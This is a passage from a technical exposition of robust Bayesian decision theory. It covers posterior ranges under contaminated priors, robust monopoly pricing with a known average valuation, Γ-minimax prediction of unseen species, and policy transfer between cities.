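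Berger and Berliner also ask how much a conclusion can vary over the whole set. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, work out such ranges for the updated mean, the variance and the probability of a set when q must have a single peak. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, requires the whole prior to keep its single peak where the favoured prior has it. In his example, a reading X has variance 1, the favoured prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and ε is 0.1. For each reading, the modeller reports the interval that has a 95% probability under the favoured prior and asks how far that probability could be off:

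| Reading | Interval | Range with any contamination | Range if the prior keeps its single peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.93 to 2.27 | 86% to 96% | 94.5% to 95.1% |
| 3 | 0.40 to 3.60 | 55% to 97% | 86.1% to 96.3% |

The 55% comes from a prior that puts 10% of its probability on a single value just above 3.60. Nobody has a reason to single out that value, which matters only because it lies next to the end of an interval that depends on the data. If the density must never rise as θ moves away from 0, that 10% has to be spread out. The modeller can then report 95% with confidence after a reading of 1, but some doubt remains after a reading of 3, which the favoured prior makes fairly unlikely.

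Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, explains the principle behind the restriction. A set that expresses doubt about a favoured prior should contain only priors the modeller could reasonably hold. It should also give wider ranges when the data and the prior conflict, as Sivaganesan's does.

When whole rules are judged before the data are seen, however, limiting the contamination's shape may achieve nothing. A symmetric contamination with a single peak can still be arbitrarily wide, which makes the average risk of ordinary shrinkage arbitrarily large. The modeller therefore also has to limit the range. Suppose the contamination must keep every player's true average between about .144 and .402, which is two units either side of the group mean. With ε = 0.1, ordinary shrinkage then has a worst-case Bayes risk of 0.44 if the contamination may take any shape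 and 0.28 if it must be symmetric with a single peak. Since 0.28 is not far above the 0.21 expected under the favoured prior, a modeller who accepts both restrictions has little reason to limit how far shrinkage moves an estimate.

### Weighting the cautious rule against the Bayes rule

Another way to express partial trust is to set a weight between two criteria. David Bickel (2012), in *Controlling the degree of caution in statistical inference*, does this after the data are in. The modeller picks a degree of caution κ between 0 and 1 and chooses the action that minimises

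κ × (worst expected loss over the updated priors) + (1 − κ) × (expected loss under the updated favoured prior).

This equals the worst case over mixtures that give the updated favoured prior a weight of 1 − κ, by the same argument as for ε-contamination. Suppose the operator favours a 5% chance of a fault but accepts anything up to 30%. After a failed test, these probabilities become 17% and 63%. The operator still runs the machine if κ is below 0.24, and runs it with probability 2/7 if κ is higher. Unlike the weight in Berger and Berliner's method, κ stays the same however badly the data conflict with the favoured prior. Bickel also warns that under standard losses the worst-case term requires strict bounds on the unknown quantity or a severely restricted choice of actions.

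Epanomeritakis and Viviano proved a result for whole rules. A planner sees an estimate of a programme's effect and can adopt the programme, reject it, or pay for a second study. The best rules have a simple form: act at once if the estimate is at least τ standard errors from zero, and otherwise pay for the study. The minimax-regret criterion gives one value of τ and the planner's prior gives another. Each τ corresponds to a significance level, and the combined rule uses the weighted average of the two levels, with weight λ on the Bayes rule. It comes with two guarantees:

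- Under the planner's prior, it achieves at least a fraction λ of the reduction in average regret that the Bayes rule offers over the minimax-regret rule.
- Its worst-case regret exceeds the lowest possible by at most a fraction λ of the Bayes rule's excess.

A planner who sets λ = 0.7 gets at least 70% of the benefit of the prior while taking on at most 70% of the extra exposure. Both guarantees hold whatever the second study costs.

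A lottery that follows the Bayes rule with probability λ, and the cautious rule otherwise, would satisfy the same two bounds in any decision problem. Its average regret is the weighted average of the two rules' average regrets, and its worst-case regret is at most the weighted average of their worst-case regrets. But a rule can satisfy both bounds and still lose more than necessary. If the machine's operator tosses a fair coin to choose between always running the machine and using the minimax lottery, the average loss at p = 0.05 is 1.02 and the loss on a faulty machine is 5.77. Capping the loss on a faulty machine at 5.77 instead gives an average loss of only 0.69.

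The planner's rule does not have this weakness. Every Bayes rule for a prior that is symmetric about zero has the threshold form, so the rule with the lowest average regret under a cap on worst-case regret also has that form. Increasing λ never increases average regret or reduces worst-case regret. The planner can therefore find the regret version of Hodges and Lehmann's solution by increasing λ until worst-case regret reaches the cap.

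The theorem requires the prior to be symmetric about zero, meaning that the planner thinks a programme is as likely to do a given amount of harm as the same amount of good. The prior therefore affects whether to gather more evidence, but not which way to decide. The theorem does not allow for information that favours one direction, such as a planner's belief that most cash-transfer programmes help, or the other 17 hitters' averages, which suggested that Clemente's would fall back towards .265.

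## Setting a price when only the average valuation is known

In the earlier problems, the minimax criterion led to a definite plan, though sometimes a poor one. In a basic pricing problem, it rates every plan the same.

A seller offers one item, which costs nothing to supply, to one buyer. The state θ is the buyer's valuation, the most the buyer would pay, and it lies between 0 and 1. The buyer accepts a price x if θ is at least x. The seller has no data, so a decision rule is just a price or a lottery over prices. Under a prior for θ, a fixed price x has an average revenue of

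x × P(θ ≥ x),

and the seller's loss is minus this amount. The guaranteed revenue of a rule is its lowest average revenue over the accepted priors.

If the seller accepts every prior, the set includes certainty that θ = 0. Under that prior no price above 0 leads to a sale, so no rule can guarantee revenue above 0. In *Robust Selling Mechanisms*, Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues (2015) call the solution under full ignorance trivial, in which the seller charges the lowest possible valuation, here 0. To get more useful advice, the seller can change the criterion or remove priors from the set.

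### Judging prices by regret

A seller who knew the buyer's valuation θ would charge exactly θ, so the seller's regret is θ minus the revenue. With a fixed price x, the regret is 1 − x if θ is 1, and almost x if θ is just below x. The best fixed price is therefore 0.5, with a worst-case regret of 0.5.

Bergemann and Schlag (2008), in *Pricing without Priors*, showed that a random price does better. When valuations lie between 0 and 1, the seller draws the price from the density 1/x on the range from 1/e (about 0.368) to 1. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives a short proof that this is the minimax-regret rule:

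1. The density is valid, because its integral from 1/e to 1 is ln 1 − ln(1/e) = 1.
2. A buyer with a valuation θ of at least 1/e accepts every price up to θ. The average revenue is the integral of x × (1/x) from 1/e to θ, which is θ − 1/e, so the regret is 1/e.
3. A buyer with a lower valuation never buys, and the regret is θ, which is less than 1/e.
4. No rule has a lower worst case. Take the prior with P(θ ≥ x) = 1/(ex) for x between 1/e and 1, which puts a probability of 1/e on exactly 1. Every price in the range then has an average revenue of x × 1/(ex) = 1/e, and lower prices bring in less. The average valuation is 2/e, so the average regret of any rule is at least 2/e − 1/e = 1/e.

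The worst-case regret is about 0.368. The seller achieves this by never selling to buyers with valuations below 0.368, because those sales would bring in little revenue. If most buyers have valuations that low, the seller earns almost nothing.

Hartline prefers a third criterion, the seller's revenue divided by the most that a seller who knew the distribution could earn. This ratio gives the same guarantee for cheap and expensive items. If valuations lie between 0.1 and 1, a random price can guarantee a ratio of 30%. In general the guarantee is 1/(1 + ln h), where h is the highest valuation divided by the lowest. It therefore falls to 0 when valuations can be arbitrarily close to 0, whereas a guarantee on regret requires only an upper limit on valuations.

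### Accepting only priors with the right average

Suppose the seller knows that the average valuation is 0.5 and accepts every prior with that mean. Carrasco and colleagues give two situations in which this set makes sense. A seller may have enough sales data to estimate an average but not a whole distribution. Or a buyer may expect the item to be worth 0.5 but learn more before buying, for example from reviews. If the seller doesn't know what the buyer will learn, the final valuation could have many distributions, all with an average of 0.5.

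Fixing the average valuation rules out the prior that puts all probability on θ = 0, which was the least favourable prior. This guarantees revenue only if valuations also have an upper limit. Kos and Messner (2015) prove in *Selling to the Mean* that the average alone guarantees no revenue, because a prior can put a tiny probability on an enormous valuation and the rest on 0.

Consider fixed prices first. For a price x below 0.5, the worst prior puts as much probability as possible just below x. The remaining probability q has to bring the average up to 0.5, and it does so most efficiently at θ = 1. This requires (1 − q)x + q = 0.5, so the chance of a sale is q = (0.5 − x)/(1 − x) and the guaranteed revenue is

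x(0.5 − x)/(1 − x).

The guaranteed revenue is largest at a price of x = 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293, where it equals 0.086. A price of 0.5 or more guarantees no revenue, because nearly every valuation could be below it.

Now suppose the seller draws the price from a density h(x) between some lowest price L and 1. A buyer with valuation θ accepts every price up to θ, so the average revenue from that buyer is the integral of x·h(x) from L to θ. If h(x) = a/x, this integral is a(θ − L), which is linear in θ, so its average depends only on the average of θ. The seller therefore earns a(0.5 − L) under every accepted prior that puts no probability below L. Under an accepted prior that does, the seller earns more, because revenue from those buyers is 0 while a(θ − L) is negative.

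The density must integrate to 1, so a = 1/ln(1/L), and the seller chooses L to maximise

(0.5 − L)/ln(1/L).

Setting the derivative to zero gives L(1 + ln(1/L)) = 0.5, so L ≈ 0.187 and a ≈ 0.596. The guaranteed revenue is 0.187, more than twice what the best fixed price guarantees.

A least favourable prior confirms that no rule does better. It has P(θ ≥ x) = L/x for x between L and 1, so it has a density of L/x² and a probability of 0.187 on exactly 1. Every price in this range has the same average revenue, x × L/x = L, and prices below L bring in less. The prior's mean is L(1 + ln(1/L)), which is 0.5 by the choice of L, so the prior belongs to the set. Kos and Messner prove that this prior and the random price form the only saddle point. The prior is less strange than the two-point priors in the drug trial and the measurement problem. Half the valuations are below 0.37, and a 1% cut in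 the price increases the chance of a sale by about 1%.

The two ways out are closely related. The minimax-regret price has the same form, with L = 1/e and a = 1, and is the best random price for a seller who knows that the average valuation is 2/e, or about 0.736. A seller who minimises regret over all priors therefore prices as if sure of a fairly high average. Once the seller has fixed the average, the choice between revenue and regret no longer matters. Someone who knew each buyer's valuation would earn 0.5 on average under every accepted prior, so average regret is always 0.5 minus average revenue. This is not true if regret is measured against someone who knows only the distribution, since that person's revenue varies from 0.187 to 0.5 across the set.

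### Why a lottery guarantees more than a fixed price

Under a single prior, the expected revenue from a lottery over prices is an average of the expected revenues from those prices, so the lottery cannot beat the best one. When the seller accepts several priors, a lottery can raise the worst-case revenue because different prices have different worst priors.

A coin toss between prices of 0.25 and 0.50 shows this. A fixed price of 0.25 guarantees revenue of 0.083, and a fixed price of 0.50 guarantees nothing. Under the worst prior for the higher price, nearly all valuations are just below 0.50. The item then almost always sells at the lower price, so the coin toss brings in 0.125 on average. Under the worst prior for the lower price, two thirds of the valuations are just below 0.25 and the rest are 1. Buyers who value the item at 1 accept either price, so the coin toss brings in a third of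 the average price of 0.375, which is also 0.125. The coin toss therefore guarantees 0.125, well above the 0.086 guaranteed by the best fixed price. The seller is hedging, like a person who tosses a coin to choose a colour in Ellsberg's urn.

A lottery over a few prices captures most of the gain. The best lottery over a given number of prices makes them equally likely and keeps a constant ratio between neighbouring prices. The best four prices are 0.22, 0.32, 0.47 and 0.69, and they guarantee revenue of 0.152. *Mean-Variance Finite-Menu Pricing* (van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden, 2026) calculates such guarantees for a seller who knows the mean and the mean absolute deviation, and proves that problem equivalent to this one. In the case that matches an average of 0.5 and a limit of 1, one price secures 46% of the highest possible guarantee, two prices 67%, four 81% and eight 90%. Reaching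 95% takes 17 prices.

Some sellers may find even a small lottery too much trouble. *An Optimal Distributionally Robust Auction* (2020) shows that if using a lottery costs more than about 0.133 of the top valuation, a fixed price is better whatever the average valuation is. At an average of 0.5, the lottery gains only 0.101 over a fixed price, so any cost above that makes the fixed price better.

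### What a wrong average costs

The formula for the revenue that the random price guarantees also applies when the seller is wrong about the average. If the true average m is at least 0.187, the guaranteed revenue is 0.596(m − 0.187). At m = 0.3 this is about 0.0675, while a seller who knew the true average could guarantee 0.087. The fixed price of 0.293 guarantees only 0.003 at m = 0.3, because almost all valuations could be just below it.

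This table compares six pricing rules. Each random price has a density proportional to 1/x between the stated lowest price and 1. The last column gives the average revenue if valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is one of the accepted priors.

| Rule | Guaranteed revenue, average 0.5 | Guaranteed revenue, average 0.3 | Largest regret, any prior | Revenue, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
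| Fixed price 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Fixed price 0.293 | 0.086 | 0.003 | 0.707 | 0.207 |
| Coin toss, 0.25 or 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.219 |
| Random price from 0.132 | 0.182 | 0.083 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Random price from 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.068 | 0.515 | 0.197 |
| Random price from 0.368 (minimax regret) | 0.132 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.200 |

Overestimating the average is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the true average is above 0.5, the random price starting at 0.187 guarantees more than 0.187. Kos and Messner show that a seller who accepts a range of averages should plan for the lowest one. For a range from 0.4 to 0.6, that means using the random price starting at 0.132. If the average is really 0.5, this seller guarantees 0.182 instead of 0.187, a small loss in exchange for protection against a lower average.

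An error in the upper limit reduces the guarantee more. If valuations can reach 2 but the seller believes the limit is 1, the random price's guarantee falls from 0.187 to 0.084, because a prior can then have an average of 0.5 with less probability on high valuations.

The last column shows how much revenue the seller gives up for the guarantee. If valuations are evenly spread, the random price brings in about a fifth less than a fixed price of 0.5. Even the fixed price of 0.293 brings in slightly more than the random price. A seller with good reason to expect a roughly even spread might prefer to start from that prior and allow for some doubt about it.

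### Sticking to the lottery

Suppose the draw produces a price of 0.9. As a fixed price, 0.9 guarantees nothing, so a seller who repeats the worst-case calculation after the draw would rather charge 0.293. The same is true of every other draw. A seller who always switches is therefore charging a fixed price of 0.293, and the guarantee falls to 0.086.

Kos and Messner assume that the seller commits to the lottery and that the prior is fixed before the draw. The second assumption is reasonable, since a buyer's valuation does not depend on the price the seller draws. A seller who recalculates after drawing 0.9 uses a new prior, the worst one for that price. But under the least favourable prior for the lottery, 0.9 has the same average revenue as any other price in the range, so the seller has no reason to change it.

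Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that a person facing Ellsberg's urns could remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin in their head, and theorists still disagree about whether this works. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) describes the dispute. *Sequentially Optimal Pricing under Informational Robustness* (2022) takes the sceptical side for a seller who sets prices over time, assuming that one who cannot commit to future prices cannot commit to a lottery either.

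The seller can avoid the temptation by publishing a menu instead of drawing a price. Carrasco and colleagues show that a tariff gives the same result. The buyer chooses a probability q of receiving the item and pays

0.111 × (e^{1.68q} − 1).

A half chance of getting the item costs 0.146 and certainty costs 0.485. A buyer with valuation θ then chooses the same probability of getting the item as under the random price, and pays the same amount on average. If the item is divisible, such as storage space, q can be the share sold, and the seller does not need a lottery. The seller must then prevent a buyer from buying two halves for 0.292 instead of the whole for 0.485.

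The need for commitment also depends on the problem. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, study an employer who knows only some of the actions open to a worker and judges each contract by its worst case. Random contracts can again do much better than fixed ones, but the best random contract does not require commitment.

### Other facts a seller may know

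*Optimal selling mechanisms under moment conditions* (Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues, 2018) solves the pricing problem for a seller who knows the first N moments, meaning the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θᴺ. The buyer's expected payment is then a polynomial of degree N in θ, adjusted so that it is never negative and never falls as θ rises. The straight line in the derivation is the case N = 1. A polynomial works because its average depends only on the moments the seller knows. The adjustment is necessary because a buyer with a high valuation can always behave like one with a lower valuation.

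A seller who knows the mean and a cap on the variance uses a parabola and no longer needs an upper limit on valuations. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of at most 0.1, the seller draws a random price between 0.30 and 0.58 and guarantees expected revenue of 0.303. Kos and Messner show that every upper limit has an equivalent cap on the variance. In this problem, capping the standard deviation at 0.30 gives the same guarantee as an upper limit of 1, although the seller tends to charge lower prices under the variance cap.

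Van Eck and colleagues find that randomising also changes how a seller who knows only the mean and variance should respond to variance. The best fixed price falls as the variance rises. If the seller randomises over two or more prices, the average price first falls and then rises, although the guaranteed revenue falls throughout. The low price keeps buyers with low valuations, and the high one earns more from the others. If the seller knows the mean absolute deviation instead of the variance, every price in the lottery falls as the deviation grows, because very high valuations can then be too rare to be worth pursuing.

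Van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden (2024) found in *Distributionally robust monopoly pricing* that a fixed price can also rise with the variance if the seller knows an upper limit on valuations. If valuations lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.5. Half of the valuations must then be 0 and half 1, so the seller should charge 1.

*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) applies the known-mean restriction outside pricing. A manager knows only the average of an employee's private information and lets the employee choose any action up to some limit. Drawing the limit at random and telling the employee the result guarantees the manager more than any fixed limit does.

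Sellers with a favoured distribution can use a set of priors around it. Bergemann and Schlag (2011), in *Robust monopoly pricing*, show that the best price is then lower than if the seller were sure of the distribution, whether the seller judges by worst-case revenue or by regret. Suppose the seller's best guess is that valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but each might be up to 0.1 lower. At any price, the worst case is that all valuations are 0.1 lower. Revenue at price x is then x(0.9 − x), and the best price falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Randomising the price cannot help, because the same prior is worst for every price.

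How doubt about the prior affects the best price depends on the form of the doubt. With an ε-contamination set that gives the even spread from 0 to 1 a weight of 0.9 and lets the remaining 0.1 follow any distribution, the worst case puts that 0.1 on a valuation of 0. A price x then guarantees revenue of 0.9 × x(1 − x), so the best price stays at 0.5 and only the guarantee falls, from 0.25 to 0.225.

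## Predicting unseen species from a few facts about the prior

The seller's state was a single number, and a formula gave the best lottery over prices. A few averages can also define a set of priors when the state is a whole population, but the modeller then has to find the rule by computation. Qiu and Luedtke (2020) do this in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* for a question ecologists often ask. If a survey has recorded 100 plants, how many species not yet recorded will appear among the next 200?

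The state is the population, meaning the number of species and the share of each. The loss is the square of the prediction's error. The question is hard because a small sample reveals little about rare species. Suppose common species make up 80% of the plants. The other 20% consists of 200 species with a share of 0.1% each in one population, and of 2,000 species with a share of 0.01% each in another. A sample of 100 contains about 20 rare plants either way. In more than a third of samples from the first population and nine tenths of samples from the second, no rare species appears more than once. If 200 more plants are sampled, they will include about 33 new rare species in the first population and 39 in the second. If 2,000 more are sampled instead, they will include about 156 and 359.

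In 1956, I. J. Good and George Toulmin published a formula that predicts how many new species a further sample will contain from the numbers of species seen once, twice and so on. If the new sample is twice the size of the old one, the prediction is 2 times the first number, minus 4 times the second, plus 8 times the third, and so on. Because the weights double at each step, chance variation in the later numbers can dominate the result. Qiu and Luedtke compare their rule with two newer methods. Orlitsky and colleagues (2016) shrink the later terms, while Shen and colleagues (2003) estimate how many species are still unseen and treat them as equally common.

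### Bounds on an average and a probability

A Bayesian ecologist would need a prior over the number of species and over every species' share. Qiu and Luedtke require much less. For each population P, let Φ(P) be the expected number of new species in the second sample. They bound the average of Φ under the prior, and require Φ to fall in a stated range with a probability of at least 95%:

| Version | Average of Φ | Range with at least 95% of the probability |
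|---|---|---|
| Strong | 45 to 50 | 40 to 55 |
| Weak | 40 to 55 | 30 to 65 |
| Nearly uninformative | 35 to 60 | 20 to 75 |

A probability is also an average, of a function equal to 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. All three sets therefore have the same form, in that each contains every prior under which the averages of certain functions g₁, …, g_K stay below limits c₁, …, c_K. Statisticians call these constraints generalised moment conditions, and the seller's known average valuation is a simple case.

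The bounds also limit the Γ-minimax rule's risk in a single population to a multiple of the guaranteed value V. If an accepted prior can give a population weight w, the risk there is at most V/w, because the risk in the other populations cannot be negative. A prior that is certain of one population with Φ between 45 and 50 satisfies the strong version, so the risk in that population is at most V. A population with Φ = 55 can have a weight of two thirds if the rest is on populations with Φ = 40, so the risk there is at most 1.5V. For a population outside the range from 40 to 55, the largest possible weight is 5%, and the limit is 20V.

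### Finding the worst prior

A smaller problem shows what a solution looks like. Ten observations come from an unknown distribution on the range from 0 to 1, and the modeller wants to estimate its mean μ under squared error. The accepted priors are those under which μ averages 0.3. Consider estimates of the form a + bX̄, where X̄ is the sample mean. For a given μ, the risk is highest if every observation is either 0 or 1, and it is then

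b²μ(1 − μ)/10 + (a − (1 − b)μ)².

The terms in μ² cancel when b = √10/(√10 + 1), or about 0.760. The risk is then a straight line in μ, so its average depends only on the average of μ, just as the seller's revenue depended only on the average valuation. Setting a = 0.3(1 − b), or about 0.072, gives the lowest average risk, 0.0121. This estimate is also the Bayes rule for an accepted prior, a beta prior with mean 0.3 and a weight of √10 imaginary observations, so no rule has a lower worst-case average risk over the accepted priors. If the modeller accepted every prior, the lowest worst-case average risk would be 0.0144.

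Few problems have such a neat solution. Noubiap and Seidel (2001), in *An Algorithm for Calculating Γ-Minimax Decision Rules Under Generalized Moment Conditions*, replace the states with a finite grid, so that a prior becomes a list of weights. The average risk and the bounds are linear in those weights. Finding the worst accepted prior for any rule is therefore a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. That prior needs only a few states. In the species problem three populations are always enough, because the average of Φ cannot be at both its upper and lower limits, so at most two of the three bounds can be reached at once.

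Their algorithm finds the best rule for a coarse grid, refines the grid and repeats. A finer grid allows more priors, so the worst case of each rule cannot fall. The algorithm can then skip any design whose worst case on a coarse grid exceeds that of a good candidate on the finer one. For some quality-control problems, this cut the computing time from several hours to a few minutes.

The worst case on a grid is only a lower limit on the true worst case. For an upper limit, Noubiap and Seidel look for a function

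s₀ + s₁g₁(θ) + … + s_K g_K(θ), with s₁, …, s_K at least 0,

that is at least as large as the rule's risk in every state. Under any accepted prior, the average risk is then at most s₀ + s₁c₁ + … + s_K c_K. If this number equals the lower limit for the best rule on the grid, that rule is Γ-minimax. The straight line in the problem with ten observations does the same job. The test works when the set of states is closed and bounded.

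Noubiap and Seidel applied the algorithm to experiments that measure the response to a drug. The modeller gives a best guess for the median effective dose and for the slope of the response, and limits their prior variances. With 14 subjects and both variances limited to 0.1, the best design with equally spaced doses gives each of two doses to seven subjects. If the limit on the slope's variance rises to 1, the best design uses ten doses. In another example, with both variances equal to 0.5, limiting the correlation between the two quantities to 0.1 changed nothing.

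Bounds on averages can also have no effect on the decision rule. Suppose θ can be any real number, the risk has an upper limit, and the modeller accepts only priors with mean 0. Such a prior can put nearly all its probability on the worst state and a tiny amount on a state far away on the other side of 0, which brings the mean back to 0. Noubiap and Seidel show that the Γ-minimax rule is then the ordinary minimax rule. The seller needed an upper limit on valuations for the same reason. In the species problem Φ lies between 0 and 200, so a bound on its average does exclude such priors.

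### From a grid of numbers to a grid of populations

A grid over a few numbers can be fine everywhere. Populations with hundreds of species leave far too many possibilities for that, so Qiu and Luedtke choose the grid as they go. Their rule is a neural network, a flexible function with many adjustable coefficients. Its inputs are the numbers of species seen once, twice and so on, together with the two existing predictions. The procedure has five steps:

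1. Choose 2,000 populations, and set the network to return the average of the two existing predictions.
2. Estimate the network's risk in each population by simulating samples, and use a linear program to find the weights that satisfy the bounds and make the average risk as large as possible.
3. Adjust the network's coefficients slightly in the direction that reduces the average risk under these weights.
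4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 4,000 times on the first grid and 200 times on each later one.
5. Add 1,000 populations and return to step 2. Stop when the enlarged grid raises the worst-case average risk by less than about 2%.

The populations added in step 5 come from a random walk that favours populations that fit the prior information and in which the current network has a high risk. Adding populations drawn without regard to risk would mostly leave the worst prior unchanged.

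### What the convergence theorems cover

Qiu and Luedtke prove that, as the grid becomes finer, the worst-case risks on the grid rise to the guaranteed value and any limit of the computed rules is Γ-minimax. The proof assumes that each rule is exactly optimal for its grid, that risks vary continuously with the rule, and that priors on the grid can approximate the accepted ones. Noubiap and Seidel give a simple case in which a grid approximation can fail. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1 and the average distance between θ and 0.3 must be zero. The only accepted prior puts all its probability on θ = 0.3, so a grid that omits 0.3 contains no accepted prior, however fine it is.

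With a neural network, it is no longer safe to assume an exactly best rule, because the worst-case risk can have many local minima as a function of the coefficients, and the theorem for the gradient method guarantees only a point near one of them. Starting from the average of two reasonable predictions makes a poor result less likely. Qiu and Luedtke also offer a method called fictitious play, in which the modeller and Nature take turns responding to the average of each other's earlier choices. It converges to the best lottery over rules for the grid when the game has a saddle point, but each turn requires finding the best rule for a given prior, which took too much computation for their networks.

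The stopping test has no guarantee either. If the added populations happen to be easy, the worst-case risk will barely rise even when the rule is far from Γ-minimax. This is a real concern because the random walk that adds populations uses a normal curve to favour those with Φ close to 47.5. Qiu and Luedtke multiply the logarithm of that curve by 30, which narrows its standard deviation from 3.8 to 0.7 species in the strong version. Other terms in the formula may push the walk further out, but the grid probably contains few of the extreme populations that accepted priors can give a 5% chance, so the reported worst cases could be too low.

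On the problem with ten observations and a known answer, the method gave the estimate 0.072 + 0.763X̄, close to the exact 0.072 + 0.760X̄. Neural networks had the same Bayes risk as the exact rule to three decimals, even when they started from random coefficients.

A modeller who can list candidate rules in advance can have a firmer guarantee. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, start with equal weights on I rules. In each round they find the accepted prior under which the weighted lottery does worst, then lower the weight of each rule according to its Bayes risk under that prior. They average the weights over all rounds. If no risk exceeds M, the worst case of the final lottery is within ε of the lowest possible for any lottery over the list after

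2M² ln(I) / ε²

rounds. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds. In a test about adopting a policy on evidence from another population, the list had 501 rules, M was about 4.25 and ε was 0.15. The formula required 9,974 rounds, which took 0.07 seconds. The lottery had a worst case of 1.458381, and the exact guaranteed value is 35/24, or 1.458333. The method still needs a worst prior in every round, which is the difficult part when the states are whole populations. An approximate one is enough: if its Bayes risk is always within δ of the worst, the final lottery is within ε + δ of the lowest possible worst case.

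Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of computing a nearly least favourable prior and using its Bayes rule. In a regret version of their test problem, that rule had a worst-case regret of 1.744, although 1.5 is achievable. They avoid this difficulty with a lottery that gives equal weight to the Bayes rules from every round. The same difficulty arose with the machine at p = 8/13, where several rules tied and only one lottery over them was minimax.

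### Results when the bounds are right

To test the species rule, Qiu and Luedtke needed a population for which they knew the answer. They used a plant survey that Miller and Wiegert published in 1989, with 1,088 observations of 188 species, and treated its proportions as those of the true population. The expected number of new species among 200 further plants, after a first sample of 100, is 48.02. In this population the method of Orlitsky and colleagues has a risk of 265 and that of Shen and colleagues a risk of 146. The computed Γ-minimax rules do better, though their advantage shrinks as the bounds loosen:

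| Version | Γ-minimax rule, true population | Γ-minimax rule, computed worst prior | Shen and colleagues, same prior | Orlitsky and colleagues, same prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 22 | 36 | 179 | 300 |
| Weak | 56 | 85 | 142 | 252 |
| Nearly uninformative | 76 | 108 | 119 | 220 |

The existing methods typically miss by about 16 and 12 species, and the new rules by about 5, 7 and 9. Under the worst prior for the nearly uninformative version, the new rule is only 9% better than the method of Shen and colleagues. The program found that prior to be the hardest on the new rule, so it may not be the hardest on the older method.

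By design, all three versions of the bounds contain the true average of 48.02, and all three are centred on 47.5. Always predicting 47.5, whatever the sample, would have a risk of at most 21 in this population, lower than any of the computed rules, because the number to be predicted varies little from sample to sample, with a variance of at most about 20. But the worst-case Bayes risk of this constant prediction over the strong set is about 1,200, because an accepted prior can give a 5% chance to populations in which almost every new plant belongs to a new species. A rule that used the sample could recognise such a population, because nearly all of the first 100 plants would belong to different species. Still, much of the improvement in the true population comes from having bounds centred close to the true average.

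The study therefore does not test what happens when the set is wrong. Suppose the true population had a Φ of 90 and the ecologist had used the strong version. The guarantee would then be only that the risk is at most 20V, which is at least 720 if the reported figure of 36 is accurate. A risk of 720 corresponds to a typical error of 27 species. Qiu and Luedtke did not calculate how the rules perform in such a population, or whether the older methods would do better there.

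Qiu and Luedtke also treated all 1,088 observations as the sample and predicted how many new species a further 2,000 would reveal. Orlitsky and colleagues' method gave 72, and Shen and colleagues' method gave 51. The Γ-minimax rules gave 51, 53 and 56 as the bounds loosened, because weaker bounds make populations with many rare species more plausible. Qiu and Luedtke expect 56 to be a better prediction than 51 for someone with little prior information. No one has drawn those 2,000 observations, and Qiu and Luedtke's argument rests on the simulation with a much smaller sample.

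### Where the prior adds little

The same method gains much less when the data already allow a good estimate. Qiu and Luedtke also estimated the population's entropy, −Σ p log p, a measure of diversity that is higher when there are more species and their shares are more equal. The true value is 4.57, and 188 equally common species would give 5.24. They compared their method with an estimator by Jiao and colleagues (2015), whose worst-case error shrinks at the best possible rate as the sample grows. The Jiao estimator's risk in the true population is 0.041.

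| Version | Average entropy | Range with at least 95% of the probability | Γ-minimax rule, true population | Γ-minimax rule, computed worst prior | Jiao and colleagues, same prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.3 to 4.7 | 4 to 5 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Weak | 4 to 5 | 3.5 to 5.5 | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| Nearly uninformative | 3.7 to 5.3 | 3 to 6 | 0.046 | 0.055 | 0.063 |

The strong bounds reduce the risk in the true population by a fifth, and the weak ones make almost no difference. With the loosest bounds, the new rule is 12% worse than the existing estimator in the true population but better under the worst prior. The final networks give the existing estimator a coefficient of 0.95 or 0.96, so training hardly changed the starting rule. On the full survey, the existing estimator gives 4.709, and the three Γ-minimax rules give 4.716, 4.708 and 4.708.

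### When the decision maker learns by acting

When a program learns by trial and error, its own actions determine what data it sees, which makes the problem harder. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. The state is an unknown environment, and a decision rule chooses each action from everything seen so far. If Nature may pick any prior, it can pick one under which every reward is zero. All rules then earn the same, just as every price guaranteed the fully ignorant seller nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore use regret, whose worst case over all priors again equals its worst case over single environments. In tests with 16 possible environments, the minimax rule had a much lower worst-case regret than the Bayes rule for a uniform prior. With infinitely many environments their algorithm has no guarantee, but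 its rule was the most robust across six test priors. They did not restrict the set of priors. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, had proposed restricting it by fixing the average of a chosen statistic, the same kind of condition as in the species problem. However, they knew of no useful way to compute the rule for larger problems.

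## Adopting a policy that was tested in another population

A larger survey would eventually have found the missing species, but some questions stay open however much data we collect. Suppose one city runs a trial of a job-training programme, and officials in a second city must decide whether to adopt it. Even a very large trial would measure the programme's effect only in the first city, not how much the effect would differ in the second.

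### The part of the prior that data cannot correct

Let φ be the programme's effect in the trial city and θ its effect in the target city. Both are in percentage points of employment, net of costs, so adoption is right when θ is positive. The officials judge the cities similar enough that the two effects differ by at most k points. With a trial of unlimited size, they would know φ exactly, but θ could be anything from φ − k to φ + k, a range called the identified set. If k is 3 and φ is 1, this set runs from −2 to 4, so the officials would still not know whether the programme would help or harm the target city.

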